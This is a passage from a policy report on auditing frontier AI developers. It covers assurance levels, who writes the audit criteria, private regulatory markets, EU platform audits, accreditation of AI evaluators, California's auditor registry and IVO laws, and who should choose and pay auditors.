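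Auditing rules also specify how sure the auditor has to be. An auditor giving reasonable assurance gathers enough evidence to state an opinion, such as "Tarn complied with its framework". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of large online platforms, defines reasonable assurance as "a high but not absolute level of assurance". An auditor giving limited assurance does less work, often relying mainly on interviews and a review of records, and reports only that nothing came to its attention to suggest that Tarn broke its promises.

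Financial auditors often treat the risk of a wrong verdict as the product of three chances: that an error occurs, that the company's controls miss it, and that the auditor misses it too. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Tarn's staff skip a required test and a 40 percent chance that its internal checks miss the omission. The chance of an uncorrected omission is then 20 percent. To keep the overall risk to 5 percent, the auditor can miss at most a quarter of such omissions. If a limited engagement accepted a risk of 15 percent, the auditor could miss three quarters. Auditors of frontier AI would mostly be guessing at these chances, because they lack the long experience that financial auditors use to estimate them.

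Both kinds of assurance concern the criteria, so an auditor can give reasonable assurance that Tarn kept a weak promise.

### Who could write the criteria

Elected governments have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, and the California panel wants the state to set minimum standards. But legislatures work slowly and agencies often lack technical staff, a problem Hadfield and Clark call the "technical deficit". China's government turned its 2023 rules on generative AI into detailed tests fairly quickly, though Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how those tests affect the quality and cost of the systems.

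Governments often leave the details to standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its committees have technical expertise, but most of their members work for companies that will adopt the standards. Large companies can also pay people to attend full-time, which few charities can afford. The public usually has to buy the finished standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer of 2022.

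Their main complaint, which they call the "democratic deficit", is that private engineers end up making political choices. They accept engineers writing the rules for steam boilers, because everyone agrees that boilers shouldn't explode. But people disagree about what counts as unfair treatment by a hiring program, and a statistical formula can't settle that. There is more agreement about biological weapons, since hardly anyone wants a model to help make them. But how strict to make a filter is still a political choice, because one that stops nearly every attacker may also stop medical researchers.

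Industry could write binding rules under government supervision. US securities brokers do this through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, whose rules the government must approve and can change. According to an article in Lawfare, the Frontier Model Forum could become a similar body for AI, but it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Developers know their models best, but they would be tempted to write rules they already meet. Government approval would help only if officials knew enough to reject a weak rule.

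### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that private regulators write the detailed rules and compete for customers. Hadfield was one of the outside experts behind the California plan, and Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.

In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, as either numbers or general principles. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Every company in the field must hire one. The private regulator writes requirements, monitors the company and can impose fines if the government authorises it to. The government checks the results and can restrict, suspend or revoke a licence.

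They expect this to address both deficits. Elected governments would still make the political choices, while the prospect of profit would draw investors and engineers to build better oversight tools. A regulator of self-driving cars, for example, might use machine learning to spot dangerous driving patterns in vehicle data. Companies could switch regulators, so each regulator would have a reason to find cheaper and less burdensome methods. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a developer could deal with one organisation even where national limits differed.

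For biological misuse, the government would announce a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would then judge applicants against the general principle about toxins. The group would decide what "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art" meant, and revise its judgement as it learned from the testers' work. It might add numerical limits later.

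One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator, because one that found fewer problems would be cheaper and more pleasant to deal with. Stricter regulators would lose customers. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* warns that the same will happen in AI auditing generally unless the market has clear rules. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the objection against current schemes for independent verification organizations, in which developers would typically select and pay the body that certifies them.

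Hadfield and Clark reply that the licence sets the required quality, so regulators can compete only on cost and efficiency. A lenient regulator would produce bad results and lose its licence, and its rivals would have a reason to expose it. The government might also have to supervise only five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. They accept that this fails if the government doesn't supervise the regulators adequately. Their examples are the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight, and the underfunded American supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

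Their reply is convincing for self-driving cars, because a government can count crashes. It is much weaker for biological weapons. The absence of an attack is little evidence that a regulator is any good, so officials would themselves have to attack the models or judge the regulator's tests, which would take much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to supply. Frontier AI also has only a handful of developers, so supervising regulators instead of companies would save the government little work. Hadfield and Clark themselves say that two or three companies would struggle to support a competitive market.

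Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used a mathematical model to examine how a government could keep private regulators from doing poor work. Good testing costs a regulator more than careless testing, and AI companies behave safely only if they see that their regulator tests well. A flat payment to every regulator doesn't help, because the careless ones receive it too. A bounty for each unsafe company caught stops funding good testing once that testing deters unsafe behaviour, because there are then no unsafe companies to catch. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

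A simplified version of the model shows how much this depends on the government discovering when regulators miss unsafe behaviour. Suppose good testing costs 1 more than poor testing and the regulator's payment is *g*. A good regulator that deters unsafe behaviour receives *g* − 1 after the extra cost. A poor one misses unsafe behaviour but keeps its payment unless the government finds out, which happens with probability *q*, so it receives *g*(1 − *q*) on average. Good testing therefore pays better only if *g* is greater than 1/*q*. If the government discovers every miss, a payment slightly above the extra cost is enough. If it discovers one in five, the payment has to be more than five times the extra cost. This is an argument about incentives, not evidence that any real market would work. Bova and colleagues also assumed fifty regulators and fifty companies.

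A pilot in Connecticut may provide some evidence. According to AI Frontiers, it lets the state approve up to five verification organizations, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU already requires yearly audits in a field where the criteria are unsettled. Under Article 37 of its Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest online platforms and search engines must hire and pay an independent auditor. The auditor checks whether they comply with rules on matters such as removing illegal content, advertising to children and explaining how the service recommends posts. One rule resembles a frontier AI framework in that each platform must assess and reduce the large-scale risks its own service creates.

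The auditor must reach reasonable assurance on each duty and choose one of three verdicts: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the overall verdict on the platform is not "positive", the auditor must include recommendations. The European Commission's rules also require auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor itself. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has doubts about the benchmark, the verdict is "positive with comments".

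Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of 19 platforms received a negative verdict in the first round, all except Wikipedia. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that in the second round, 19 platforms received a negative verdict, one a positive verdict and one a positive verdict with comments, in reports that came out in late 2025, while two platforms didn't publish a report. *Compact* is a magazine from KPMG, the accounting firm that audited TikTok.

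These figures overstate how tough the audits were. A "negative" verdict can mean either that a platform generally broke its duties or that it complied with some exceptions. The most common failure was on a fairly narrow duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. KPMG counted negative verdicts on this duty in 43 percent of reports.

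Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first reports and found that many auditors avoided the hard questions. EY, which audited Facebook, generally copied the words of the law as its criteria and added Meta's definitions where they existed. Its contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal material, and Meta's threshold started at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Publishing that definition was useful because outsiders could now criticise it, but EY never said whether it was good enough.

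EY also gave no verdict on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the duty to assess large-scale risks. It explained that the Commission was investigating the company and might have evidence that contradicted EY's findings. Holznagel sees no legal basis for withholding a verdict on these grounds, and doing so left the audit without a conclusion on some of the duties that regulators were most worried about. On YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, although recommending videos is a large part of what YouTube does.

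FTI Consulting, which audited X, did better. It assessed X's risk management despite an open investigation and reported that it had seen no evidence of robust and effective risk assessments. Where the law requires "clear" and "intelligible" terms of service, FTI ran readability tests and disclosed the standard it had used, which shows that auditors could turn vague words into something they could check. FTI also found more violations than the other auditors, but Holznagel concedes that X may have complied less.

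Solarova and colleagues compared the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and also found inconsistent methods and too little technical depth. They cite earlier research on why auditors shouldn't rely on a platform's description of its own algorithm. TikTok told test accounts that it showed them 34 percent of their videos because they had commented on similar ones, but the accounts had never commented on anything. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users and record what the algorithm shows them.

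*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), which studied all 19 first-round reports, notes that financial auditors had decades to develop their standards, while platforms still use different measures and formats. Some of the weakness may therefore be temporary. But the Commission's rules encourage auditors to start from the platform's benchmarks, and more experience won't change that. An AI law could avoid the problem by requiring auditors to publish their own interpretation of each duty and to say where the company's falls short.

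### Revising the criteria as models change

Tarn's fifty questions will soon be out of date, even if they are good now. The next model might answer them all correctly, the questions might leak into its training data, or it might gain tools that make a test of factual knowledge irrelevant. A law that named those questions would then require a useless test until the legislature amended it.

One solution, proposed by Hadfield and Clark, is to put the required outcome in the law and let an expert body revise the tests. Rules on who may approve a release can probably last for years, but tests of a model's abilities may need to change with every major release. Brundage and colleagues also propose that each audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, if Tarn's auditor had tested a model without internet access, the finding would lapse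 when Tarn connected the model to the internet.

When the criteria change often, companies can't prepare for them and the public can't easily compare this year's result with last year's. Solarova and colleagues see the same tension in platform audits, where rigid standards would fall behind new algorithms and loose ones would leave each auditor to improvise. If each version of the criteria were dated and named in the audit report, readers could at least tell when a better result came from an easier test. It also matters who makes the changes, because a developer that writes its own criteria can weaken them.

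Europe's experience suggests that writing the first version of the standards can take longer than lawmakers expect. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and relies on European standards bodies for the detail. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. In the 2026 version of their article, Hadfield and Clark still found no operational standards for what makes an AI system unbiased, explainable, robust or subject to human oversight.

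The public should be able to read such standards for free once they are published. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that European standards must be freely available if EU law treats them as a way to show compliance. Until standards exist for general-purpose models, the Code of Practice takes their place, and developers that sign its safety chapter write their own frameworks.

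## Accrediting and licensing the auditors

Two auditors can apply the same criteria to the same developer and reach different verdicts because one is better at the job. The developer may not know which is better, or may prefer the worse one. Under accreditation, an oversight body examines auditors before anyone relies on their reports.

Governments can use an existing procedure to accredit AI auditors. Accreditation bodies have long examined laboratories, inspectors and certifiers in other industries, and the international standard ISO/IEC 17011 sets out how they should do it.

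### An applicant's path to accreditation

Suppose Osier, a fifteen-person firm that tests whether AI models can break into computers, applies to an accreditation body. It begins by defining its scope, the exact work it wants recognized. "Testing AI" would be too broad, because skill in testing for computer intrusion is no evidence that Osier could test for biological misuse. Similar-sounding scopes can also mislead customers. CREST, a non-profit that represents the cybersecurity industry, launched an accreditation for "AI-enabled Penetration Testing" in July 2026, according to Professional Security's *AI-enabled penetration testers accredited*. That accreditation covers how security testers use AI in their own work, while a separate one, released in August, is for firms that test the security of AI. A developer that confused the two could hire a firm with no proven skill at attacking models.

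The accreditation body then checks whether it has assessors who understand the work, and should decline Osier's application if it doesn't. This may be the hardest step for frontier AI, because many of the people who could judge Osier's methods work for its competitors or for the developers it tests.

Osier also submits its test methods, its rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and its procedure for correcting errors in its reports. The assessors want proof that the staff are competent. A degree or a famous former employer is weak proof, so the assessors interview the testers, read their past reports and check who has the authority to sign reports. If only two of the fifteen can find serious flaws in a model, the accreditation effectively depends on those two, and Osier should have to report it when either leaves.

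The assessors then watch Osier do a real job. An American accounting firm, Sensiba (2026), went through this step to audit AI agents under a private standard called AIUC-1. It received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026, carried out a "witness audit" of the customer-service company Cresta while the accrediting body observed, and announced its full accreditation in November. The accrediting body, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched the standard and runs the technical tests behind each certificate. ISO/IEC 17011 forbids accreditation bodies from offering the services they accredit, so a body that followed it couldn't combine these roles.

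Watching an applicant do one evaluation provides weak evidence of its competence, since it will send its best people and may get lucky. A mediocre evaluator that finds only half of hidden dangerous abilities has an even chance of passing a single test. If the accreditation body gave it five models with a different ability planted in each, it would have only about a 3 percent chance of finding all five. But an evaluator that finds 90 percent of such abilities would also fail about four times in ten, so the accreditation body would need more models or a lower pass mark. Laboratories in other fields take comparable "proficiency tests", in which several laboratories test the same sample and compare results. For AI, someone would have to build the models, keep them secret and replace them as applicants learned what to look for.

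People who took no part in the assessment decide whether to accredit Osier. They can refuse, or grant a narrower scope than Osier asked for, and Osier can appeal. Under ISO/IEC 17011, an accreditation cycle lasts at most five years, and the accreditation body must reassess a sample of the work at least every two years. That schedule is reasonable for a laboratory that tests concrete, but Osier's methods could be obsolete within months. An accreditation body for AI evaluators would probably have to return every year, and again whenever Osier substantially changed its methods.

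If Osier's work deteriorates, the accreditation body can narrow the scope of its accreditation, suspend the accreditation until Osier fixes the problem, or withdraw it. Withdrawal doesn't settle what happens to the reports Osier has already signed, so a law that relies on accreditation should specify whether the developers covered by those reports have to repeat their audits.

### Which standards fit a model evaluator

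ISO/IEC 17011 governs the accreditation body. The applicant has to meet a different standard, which depends on the kind of work it does.

| Standard | Written for | Fit with model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Good for repeatable tests, poor for improvised attacks on a model |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Good for expert judgement of safeguards and procedures |
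| ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | Certifiers of management systems | Poor, because the certifier examines the organisation and need not test a model |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Possible once there is a suitable standard for a model to meet |

Osier would probably apply as a laboratory. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that its methods measure what they are supposed to measure, to evaluate the uncertainty in its results, and to keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the test. An accredited laboratory testing Tarn, the imaginary developer, would have had to record whether it allowed one attempt at each task or ten. The standard is harder to apply to an expert who spends two weeks improvising attacks on a filter, because a second expert might find different weaknesses without either being wrong.

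Inspection gives the inspector more room to use professional judgement in deciding whether something meets a general requirement, which is close to what an embedded evaluator does when reviewing Tarn's controls. But an accreditation body can check a measurement more easily than an opinion. In Shlegeris's terms, ISO/IEC 17025 suits fact generation and ISO/IEC 17020 is closer to evidence analysis, so a firm doing both would probably need both accreditations.

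ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the only one of these standards written for AI. It applies to certifiers that check companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard described in the previous section. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for such certifiers, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for what their auditors must know about AI and how much time they must allow for an audit. These additions are useful because an auditor experienced in factory quality systems may know nothing about training data. But a certifier could meet both standards without ever testing a model for dangerous abilities, and customers might assume that an "accredited AI auditor" has done such testing.

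A product certifier would state that a particular version of Tarn's model met a standard. No suitable standard exists for frontier models yet. Even if one did, the certificate would apply only to the version examined, and developers update their models often.

### California's compulsory registry

California doesn't require auditors to hold any of these accreditations. In September 2026 it created a compulsory registry under AB 1405 and an optional designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs) under SB 813. Neither law requires developers to be audited.

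From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, Osier would give its contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any accreditations it holds and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It would also submit an operating procedure, with trade secrets redacted, that names the standards it follows and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The Agency would publish this information and issue a number that Osier must display in its advertising.

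The law doesn't require the Agency to test Osier's competence before registering it. Most of the obligations apply when Osier conducts an audit. It must assign people who together have the necessary skills, follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, and state in each report what it couldn't examine. It may not audit its own earlier work, or accept a job if a relationship with the developer would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Anyone who had a significant role in the matter as the developer's employee during the previous 12 months may not work on the audit.

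An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for a year after auditing it, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The enacted law only stops the people doing an audit from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on it, so an Osier employee could apply to work at Tarn as soon as they finished auditing it.

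Any member of the public can report misconduct through the Agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do so. The Agency may investigate these reports. It can remove an auditor from the registry and refer it to the Attorney General for any violation of the law, but it must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The law doesn't provide for routine inspections, and New York City's experience with its hiring law suggests that complaints alone may reveal few bad auditors.

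A licensed accountant or accounting firm counts as meeting the independence and reporting rules if it follows its own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates any violation. The Board had warned the legislature in 2025 about overlapping responsibilities for supervising auditors. The exemption for accountants reduces that overlap, but it means two auditors doing the same work can be subject to different independence rules. The accounting profession's code requires competence, but an accounting licence is no evidence that someone can evaluate an AI model.

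The registry may also miss much of the work that frontier evaluators do. A covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether Tarn followed its published framework would count, because California law requires large developers to follow theirs. Measuring whether Tarn's model can break into a computer doesn't obviously count, so Osier might not have to register unless the Agency uses its rulemaking power to settle the point.

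### California's optional designation

The IVO designation is closer to accreditation because the Agency judges the applicant's competence. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), Osier would submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and documents that let the Agency check its application. The Agency has to consider at least four things:

- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable ways to measure them
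- whether it has enough technical expertise
- whether it manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses

An IVO may charge a company the market rate, but the payment may not depend on the result.

The Agency must also write a procedure for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider include ignoring appropriate standards, misrepresenting facts in an application or report, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the organisation's integrity or competence. Including cybersecurity is sensible because Osier would hold working methods for getting past Tarn's safeguards, and a break-in at Osier could expose them.

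An IVO reports to the Agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. It summarises its methods and describes any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence. It doesn't have to report what its audits found or which of its conclusions later proved wrong, although that information would be more useful for judging its work.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill partly because it set so few minimum qualifications. The bill did not require applicants to have a particular amount of experience, a record of similar work, recognised accreditation or independent validation of their methods. That criticism also applies to the enacted text, which specifies what the Agency should consider but not what standard applicants must meet. The Agency could still add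 such requirements, but demanding long experience would favour organisations that already work with the developers, because they have the most experience of testing frontier models.

The law firm summary on Mondaq describes IVO status as a tier on top of registration, but SB 813 doesn't clearly require IVOs to register first. Its definitions are awkward because an IVO must be an "AI auditor", meaning someone who conducts compliance audits, yet another clause lets an IVO register without conducting them. An evaluator like Osier would fit best in the IVO tier, so the Agency should clarify whether such an evaluator may apply.

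California Governor Newsom's executive order sets earlier dates for both schemes. SB 813 gave the Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the IVO criteria, but the order requires it to publish them by 1 May 2027. The order also opens the registry on 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029. It doesn't change the date on which unregistered audits become illegal, so registration will be voluntary for 13 months.

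Neither the order nor SB 813 sets a deadline for the Agency to designate its first IVO. When the Illinois audits begin in January 2028, a developer could cite a California designation as evidence that its auditor is competent, but only if California has designated an IVO by then.

### Whether the registry came too early

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued in 2025 that AB 1405 was premature because the field lacked comprehensive standards, qualified auditors and a clear system of oversight, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). They said the bill would produce inconsistent audits and damage trust in auditing. They wanted the state to encourage voluntary assessments first, including self-assessments by companies.

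The bill regulated auditors and left other laws to decide who must hire one, so their complaint that it imposed mandatory audits was mistaken. Their worry about trust is reasonable, though, because customers are more likely to see the state-issued number in an auditor's advertisements than the legally required disclaimer on the Agency's website that registration is not an endorsement.

Supporters replied that a new field needs some structure before it can grow. The privacy group Oakland Privacy, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), said a registry would help companies that had never bought an audit find a qualified auditor. The registry would be of limited help if auditors could register without a test of their qualifications, though customers could still compare the methods and accreditations they list.

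The history of California's AI bills gives supporters a better argument. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists four recent bills that dropped an audit requirement from an earlier version, including SB 53, which became the state's frontier AI law. Business groups had objected that AI auditors lacked professional standards and oversight. The committee inferred that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. The state could wait indefinitely if lawmakers won't require audits until there are recognised auditors, and won't recognise auditors until there are standards and a demand for audits. However, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote AB 1405, so she had an interest in this conclusion. Some companies might also have opposed mandatory audits even with a framework in place.

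The July 2026 version of SB 813 went further towards meeting the Chamber's objection by creating a commission to write both minimum and more demanding standards for AI systems. The Chamber objected to that too, arguing that the commission's seven members could not know enough about every field that uses AI. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the duty to write standards. The bill now requires the Agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety.

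California therefore enacted the registry without the part of the package that would have supplied the missing standards, so the Chamber's objection applies more strongly to the final laws than to the July version. The registry is still useful as a directory and a place to send complaints.

### Federal, Virginian and British plans

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill called the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs and set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted material. The Center could suspend or revoke an IVO's licence.

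The Center would also receive the audit results, which could make it a better judge of auditors than California's Agency. If Osier found nothing wrong at Tarn in March and another licensed auditor found serious failings in September, the Center could ask why. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the Agency would normally see it only during an investigation.

The draft also has the Center evaluate AI systems itself, which conflicts with the separation that ISO/IEC 17011 requires of accreditation bodies. The Center might favour auditors who use its own methods, or hesitate to discipline one for missing something its own tests had missed. But officials who test models are more likely to recognise bad testing. The Center could keep that expertise and reduce the conflict by giving licensing decisions to staff who don't run evaluations.

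Virginia has taken the more cautious approach of studying licensing first. This avoids giving official status to methods that may soon be obsolete, but does nothing about poor auditors in the meantime.

The British government's roadmap for third-party AI assurance, published in September 2025, concentrates on the people who do the work. The government planned to convene experts to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assurance professionals need, which could later support a certification scheme. California's business groups wanted close to the same sequence. This focus on individuals suits a field in which the firms are new and only a few people have the useful skills. But a certified tester can still do poor work if her employer gives her two days and no access to the model, so the firm needs checking as well.

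### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU uses private organisations called notified bodies to assess some products before sale, and the AI Act extends this method to certain high-risk AI systems. An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to an authority in its own country, describing the assessments it is competent to carry out and the types of AI it covers. It can use an accreditation certificate or other evidence to show that it meets the Act's requirements on competence and independence. The Commission and other member states have two weeks to object if the applicant has a certificate and two months if it doesn't. National authorities can later restrict, suspend or withdraw an organisation's designation as a notified body.

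The British Standards Institution (BSI) is seeking to become a notified body for high-risk biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, BSI is running its assessment service as a pilot, which can help companies prepare, but it can't issue the official certificate until it is designated. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

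For most other high-risk uses on the Act's list, including hiring, providers can assess their own systems without a notified body. The scheme also doesn't cover general-purpose models, so a notified body for facial recognition would have no official standing to evaluate a frontier model.

### Testing laboratories for workplace equipment

For decades, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has recognised private laboratories to test and certify electrical and other equipment for use in workplaces. The manufacturer chooses the laboratory and pays it.

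OSHA recognises each "nationally recognized testing laboratory" for a list of specific test standards, so a laboratory approved to test one kind of equipment can't automatically certify another. Applicants must show that they have the right staff and equipment, that they are independent of manufacturers and users, and that they handle complaints properly. They must also inspect factories to check that products still match the sample they tested. OSHA publishes its preliminary finding on each applicant and invites public comments before it decides. The first recognition lasts five years.

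Much of this would transfer well to AI. Public comment would let former clients and independent researchers report poor work that Osier had left out of its application. An evaluator could also do the equivalent of a factory inspection by checking that the model Tarn offers to customers is the one it submitted for testing. But OSHA's laboratories work from detailed standards, which might specify how hot a part may get or how much current may leak. Without similar standards for frontier models, a government that copied OSHA's procedure would have little to measure applicants against.

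### Medical-device certifiers before and after the PIP scandal

An auditor's official status didn't prevent one of Europe's worst failures of product oversight. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, a notified body for medical devices, had approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants.

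TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP hid the evidence of its fraud beforehand. During those years TÜV Rheinland didn't inspect the company's business records or have the implants examined. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court convicted the company's founder in 2013.

In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that, under the rules then in force, a notified body had to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. A company that hid such evidence well could therefore avoid the checks most likely to uncover it.

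Designation was also weak. Each country chose its own notified bodies, but a certificate from any of them let a manufacturer sell throughout the EU. A lenient national authority could attract business to its own country while patients across the EU bore the risk.

The EU tightened the rules after the scandal. From 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states joined national authorities in assessing notified bodies, which made it harder for a country to approve a weak one. The Commission also recommended unannounced visits to manufacturers, which a 2017 regulation made compulsory at least once every five years. The regulation also required closer checks on the devices. Fewer notified bodies qualified under the new rules, which contributed to shortages.

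An audit of a frontier developer could fail in the same way. Tarn could show Osier tidy logs for one version of its model while customers used another, and a visit arranged weeks ahead would give staff time to prepare. An accreditation body should check whether Osier compares the logs with the model customers are using and whether its contracts allow unannounced visits. California's laws don't require either, but the Agency could include both in the criteria it must publish by May 2027.

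## Choosing and paying the auditor

Accreditation limits which auditors a developer can use, but the developer may still pick the one it likes best and drop it after a bad report. The Indian state of Gujarat certified its pollution auditors, required them to hold relevant degrees and threatened to strike off any that cheated, but the factories still chose and paid them. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors often reported that factories met pollution limits when they didn't.

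### State bodies, companies and nonprofits

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked at who audits in nine other fields. Eight of their cases are American: aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms.

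The researchers divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and recorded who did each job. They scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven factors, such as how badly an accident could hurt outsiders, how sensitive the evidence is and how few companies dominate the market. Some scores rely on rough stand-ins, such as using specialists' salaries to estimate how rare the auditors' skills are.

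Public bodies do much of the auditing in nuclear cybersecurity, which averaged 2.66, and aviation, which averaged 2.43. For radio devices, which averaged 1.43, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors. Public bodies generally do more where the possible harm is large and poorly understood, the evidence is sensitive, auditing is expensive and there are few companies to audit.

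Stein and colleagues therefore recommend dividing AI audits between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, would test for the most severe risks, especially where the tester needs deep access to the model. Private firms, under public oversight, would check procedures, most security measures and results on standard sets of questions. At Tarn, the imaginary developer, a government team would test whether the model could help someone make a weapon, and a private firm would check whether the safety committee had met.

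This is a sensible division, but the case studies give it only modest support. They describe what governments do, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether it works. AI's score ranged from 1.7 to 2.86, so it could belong just above credit ratings, which scored 1.5, or above nuclear cybersecurity. The score for credit ratings is doubtful too. Stein and colleagues rated the potential harm to outsiders as low, based on an entry in Britain's national risk register about a technical failure at a bank, even though bad ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

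The history of how audit regimes develop may be more useful. In aviation, medical products and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned from continued access to information, wrote more standardised guidelines and gradually left more of the auditing to private firms. A government could do the same with AI.

Stein and colleagues don't treat nonprofits such as METR as a separate type of auditor. A nonprofit can refuse Tarn's money, but it still needs donors and Tarn's permission to see the model. A commercial firm can expand quickly when demand rises, but it depends on repeat customers. If the law gives a state body access, it doesn't need Tarn's fees or goodwill. But it may hire slowly, and its ministers may want the national AI industry to look safe.

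### When the rated company pays

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower, or the bank selling the bond, usually chooses the agency and pays it. Before 2008, bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted, as Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio. She thinks the same problem could arise with AI audits.

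The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. That alone doesn't prove the fees were to blame, because many people with nothing to sell also misjudged the American housing market. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that provide better evidence. In one, Griffin and Tang compared two teams within the same agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex loan-backed securities more accurately than the team closer to the agency's business, and the difference between the teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

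Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the rated companies had more business at stake. This pattern would be hard to explain just by that agency knowing more about the companies it works with.

Reforms since then have left the basic arrangement in place, and sellers can still choose who rates their bonds. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's Attorney General to charge bond sellers upfront, so that an agency would no longer have to produce a rating the seller liked to earn its fee. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services agencies could sell to the companies they rated. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to some complex securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and the Securities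 and Exchange Commission never adopted the system.

Investors can eventually identify a lenient credit rating agency because they learn which bonds default. Catastrophic AI risks provide no such regular test of an auditor.

### Regulators, insurers and shared funds

If a regulator chooses the auditor, the auditor has to please the regulator to get more work. This is an improvement if the regulator wants accurate findings. But officials who have promoted a national AI company may not welcome evidence that it is reckless, and officials who fear blame for an accident may prefer an auditor that objects to everything. California's expert panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors. Assigning them at random would reduce officials' influence over the choice.

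An insurer might be better placed to choose the auditor. Suppose Tarn buys insurance against damage its models cause, and the insurer hires Osier, the fifteen-person evaluator from the previous section, before setting the price. If Osier understates the risk, the insurer charges too little and loses money on claims. If Osier overstates it, the insurer charges too much and Tarn buys from another insurer. The insurer therefore has a reason to want an accurate estimate of the losses it covers.

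But insurance policies cap what they pay. If Tarn's policy pays at most $500 million and an accident causes $50 billion in damage, the insurer bears 1 percent of the loss and has little reason to investigate risks beyond its cap. Tarn can also shop for a lenient insurer, as bond sellers shopped for lenient rating agencies. Insurance should work better for frequent, moderate losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records, because insurers can learn from past claims.

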